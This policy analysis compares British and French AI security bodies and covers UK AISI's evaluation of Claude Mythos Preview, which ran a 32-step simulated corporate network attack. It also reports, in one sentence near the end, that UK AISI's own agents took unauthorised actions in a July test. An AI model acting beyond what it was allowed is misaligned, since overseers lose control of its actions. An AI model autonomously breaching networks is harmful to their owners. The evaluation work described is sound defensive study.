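Peter Kyle, then science and technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee in writing that the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department.

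Accounts differed on how much this changed. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new scope a significant departure from the institute's 2023 mandate, which had included social harms such as bias and misinformation. Both descriptions are fair, because the testers had always spent much of their time on dangerous capabilities, but the institute now had a reason to turn down work on discrimination.

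Lutnick narrowed CAISI's tasks in much the same way in June 2025, but he also left out autonomous behaviour by models. Kyle, by contrast, wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the government must not ignore them. He also told UK AISI to take a leading role in testing models, wherever they came from and whether or not the public could download them. The American testing programme of 2026 left out downloadable models.

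The institute gained new partners when it was renamed. Its criminal misuse team was to work with the Home Office, partly on ways to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's research organisation. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) describes the partnership with Dstl as a turn towards using frontier models in defence, and warns that such models have security weaknesses. Those weaknesses are a good reason for care in military purchasing but a weaker argument against the partnership, since somebody has to find them and Kyle described the joint work as assessing what models can do.

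### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

Britain already had a third body in the field, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government announced at a NATO conference in November 2024. Its initial funding was £8.2 million from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security work across departments (LASR, 2024). The University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* lists the partners as Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, the Alan Turing Institute, the Foreign Office, DSIT, GCHQ, the NCSC and Plexal, a company that runs innovation programmes. *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* adds Dstl and UK AISI, and reports that the government invited private companies to contribute money.

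That article also remarked that UK AISI seemed to cover much of the same ground. In principle, LASR studies how to secure AI systems, while UK AISI measures what a model could do in the wrong hands. But Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security for UK national security* describes LASR's mission as reducing risks "to and from AI", which includes both. Oxford's research for LASR includes weaknesses in AI supply chains and how ready countries are to secure AI, neither of which UK AISI's model tests would address. The overlap is probably small in practice, and £8.2 million is too little to support a second model-testing programme.

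The UK also has the Alan Turing Institute, its national institute for data science and AI. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked how the institute's remit differed from UK AISI's. Clark (2025) answered in *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* that UK AISI exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop ways to reduce them.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

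Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had tested it before release and published its results within days in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

The testers began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level challenges. No model had completed one before April 2025. But each challenge tests only a few skills, while a real intruder has to carry out many steps in sequence across several machines.

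To measure that, UK AISI had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens could expect to do better.

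Mythos completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which is too small a sample to estimate its success rate precisely. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. In May a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to the UK AI Security Institute. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Better evidence of improvement came from a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. The April version never completed it and got stuck in the ordinary office computers, while the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts.

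UK AISI drew limited conclusions from the test. The testers had told Mythos to attack and had given it access to the network, which nobody was defending, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access, but it could not tell whether the model would beat good defences. It planned to build networks with active monitoring and real-time response.

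British officials described UK AISI's finding on Mythos differently. In *AI cyber threats*, two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), told business leaders on 15 April that UK AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Six days later, in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026), a director of the communications regulator, told operators of essential services that it was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. UK AISI's evaluation supports either description, since it reported continued improvement on the single challenges and a significant improvement on the long attack. The ministers also wrote that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, down from eight, but did not explain what was doubling.

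### What the NCSC advised

UK AISI's report ended by recommending regular updates, strict access controls, secure configuration and good logs, and referred readers to the NCSC for details. Kendall and Jarvis also directed companies to the NCSC, asking boards to discuss cyber risk, get its Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers protection against the most common attacks, and sign up for its early warnings. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, published his own letter in the *Financial Times* urging organisations to raise their standards, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*.

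None of these measures was new, and the ministers said so. They fit the test's findings, because Mythos had beaten only undefended networks, which was a reason to defend more of them. But neither body published a test of whether Mythos could get through a network that met the NCSC's own standard. That would be an obvious experiment for the two to run together, and the defended networks that UK AISI was planning would make it possible.

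In *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (Manthorpe, 2026), Horne called models such as Mythos "warning shots" and wanted "10 times urgency". But he said he did not currently consider AI a national security threat, because the models were exposing more weaknesses rather than inventing new attacks.

In May the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all kinds of software, because he expected AI to expose flaws that software makers had left in their products for years (The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*). An organisation that normally tests each update for a fortnight would have to decide in advance which ones to install sooner.

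The NCSC then began to plan defences that use AI. In July it published the outline of a "Cyber Shield" developed with DSIT. According to FutureScot, "red" agents would look for weaknesses while "blue" agents detected and contained intrusions, and organisations would keep control of their own agents. Some of the technology did not exist yet, including AI that owners could trust to change live systems safely. Keast-Butler had said in May that GCHQ had developed the blueprint (SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026)). The intelligence agency was therefore supplying ideas for civilian defence as well as secret information.

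By late November, the NCSC had warned the country to be ready for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee there was evidence that AI had helped in an attack on the work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

### Searching the government's own code

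Specialists from UK AISI and the NCSC worked together in weekly hackathons in 2026. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and DSIT, gave teams from nine government organisations access to frontier models to search public code for flaws. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in model fees, about £32 each. The total excludes staff time, which probably cost more because people had to check the results and repair the flaws.

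One serious flaw was in an automated process that supported an important digital service. An outsider could post a specially written comment on a proposed code change, and the process would run part of the comment as a command. This could have let an attacker steal passwords and tamper with the code. The departments repaired all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had used them.

The teams found that the design of the search mattered more than the choice of model, which was consistent with UK AISI's earlier research. One team had six AI agents check each other's conclusions in turn before a person reviewed them. UK AISI contributed knowledge of the models, and the NCSC contributed knowledge of attacks. The departments owned the code, so the exercise did not raise the hardest question about flaws that a government finds with AI, which is whether to tell an outside vendor.

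### Money, staff and Parliament

*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) puts UK AISI's technical staff at more than a hundred. The Associated Press's comparison of the institute with its American counterpart implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, along with £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The report does not give the period the £120 million covers. The NCSC's spending is harder to establish because the government publishes one total for its three main intelligence agencies.

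The institute's place in government has been less secure than its funding. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, broke up DSIT and moved UK AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, feared a year of disruption, which he called "an eternity in AI". The Institute for Government, a think tank, saw little reason to dismantle the department and warned that such changes can cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

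The move also has advantages for UK AISI. It is now closer to the officials who handle national security. The fund that first paid for LASR had already moved to the Cabinet Office in April, as Starmer (2026) told Parliament. In September the institute's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). On 30 November Burnham had UK AISI publish a letter warning him about AI systems that build their own successors, and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The Straits Times reported that the institute also told him current safety techniques had "significant limitations".

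Members of Parliament have complained more about difficulty reaching the institute than about overlap between its work and the NCSC's. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September that a meeting it requested in July had not been confirmed until that week, and that the date offered fell when members were away. The Treasury Committee put questions about frontier models to the NCSC in June. Neither a parliamentary committee nor the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, appears to have published a study of how the two bodies' work overlaps. Such a study is less likely because the committee that oversees GCHQ meets mostly in secret and does not supervise UK AISI.

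UK AISI is not a regulator, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) says it must tread carefully as calls for regulation grow. In October Narayan announced amendments to a cybersecurity bill that would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. He also asked UK AISI, the NCSC and the culture and digital department to develop ways of containing incidents caused by AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. UK AISI's own agents took unauthorised actions in a July test. A legal duty to report would go further than the voluntary American practices, but the announcement shares one of their faults because it does not put any of the three bodies in charge.

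### INESIA and ANSSI

France announced its institute on 31 January 2025, shortly before it hosted an international AI summit. INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, is a network of four existing bodies with no legal personality of its own:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory
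- PEReN, a government team that helps regulators to examine digital platforms

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise steer the network together. Security and industrial officials have therefore shared control from the start, whereas the American government has them in separate departments with separate centres. The network cost little to create and did not need to recruit a new staff. But its members keep their own budgets and priorities, so urgent tests compete with their other work.

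The founding announcement gave INESIA three tasks: analysing systemic risks to national security, supporting the regulation of AI, and evaluating the performance and reliability of models. Its programme for 2026 and 2027 keeps to the same themes. The regulatory task reflects European law and has no equivalent at the American centre, which opposes burdensome foreign rules.

INESIA's clearest public results come from joint exercises with other countries' institutes. In one, published in 2025, testers compared the safeguards of a model from the French company Mistral and one from Google in ten languages, including French. The safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. A later exercise tested AI agents, with one part on leaks and fraud and another on cybersecurity. These exercises are useful work on methods, but INESIA does not seem to have published anything comparable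 to UK AISI's report on Mythos.

ANSSI, the network's cybersecurity member, has more than 600 staff and has been part of the SGDSN since the agency's creation in 2009. It protects government networks, supervises the security of critical operators and helps victims of serious attacks. It also certifies security products that private laboratories have tested. Evaluators have about 25 working days to assess a product for one of its certificates. This limit avoids the long waits of the old American product evaluations and might suit AI models that change quickly.

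ANSSI has no foreign-intelligence mission. That work belongs mainly to the DGSE, the external intelligence service, which is part of the armed forces ministry. ANSSI therefore gains nothing from leaving a reported software flaw open. Since 2024, French law has required software publishers to tell ANSSI about significant vulnerabilities in their products, a duty that would be much harder to accept if the reports went to the NSA or GCHQ.

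The separation has limits. ANSSI works with the intelligence services and the military cyber command in a centre that coordinates responses to major attacks, so they can still share information. The law also lets state services enter an attacker's system to study an attack and stop its effects, which goes beyond passive defence. Like NIST's centre, ANSSI depends on other services for intelligence about foreign hackers. France does not appear to have published rules for what the DGSE does with flaws it finds itself.

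### What depends on the constitution and on size

A British prime minister can create, merge or abolish departments without an act of Parliament, and Burnham used this power to move UK AISI within weeks of taking office. An American president can rename a centre or give it new instructions, but needs Congress to abolish a department or fund a large new institution. The French constitution makes the prime minister responsible for national defence, and the SGDSN's authority to bring ministries together comes from that role. No American official below the president has comparable authority over both Commerce and the War Department.

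The EU's AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising the most capable general-purpose models, so France's INESIA can support regulation without being the authority that large developers have to satisfy. Britain has left the EU and has to rely on its own laws and on developers' consent.

Size matters most for access. Most leading developers are American, and Britain can test their models only while the companies and Washington allow it. In June a minister told the Lords that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The Trump administration later blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Narayan could not announce until October that UK AISI had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon.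 France has its own developer, Mistral, but would face the same obstacle in testing American models.

A smaller government also makes it easier for one body, such as the NCSC, to advise everybody. But Britain and France have almost the same population, and both have a prime minister who can coordinate ministries, so neither size nor constitution explains why the NCSC belongs to an intelligence agency and ANSSI doesn't. The two countries made different choices about whether to keep their cyber defenders close to the people who collect intelligence.
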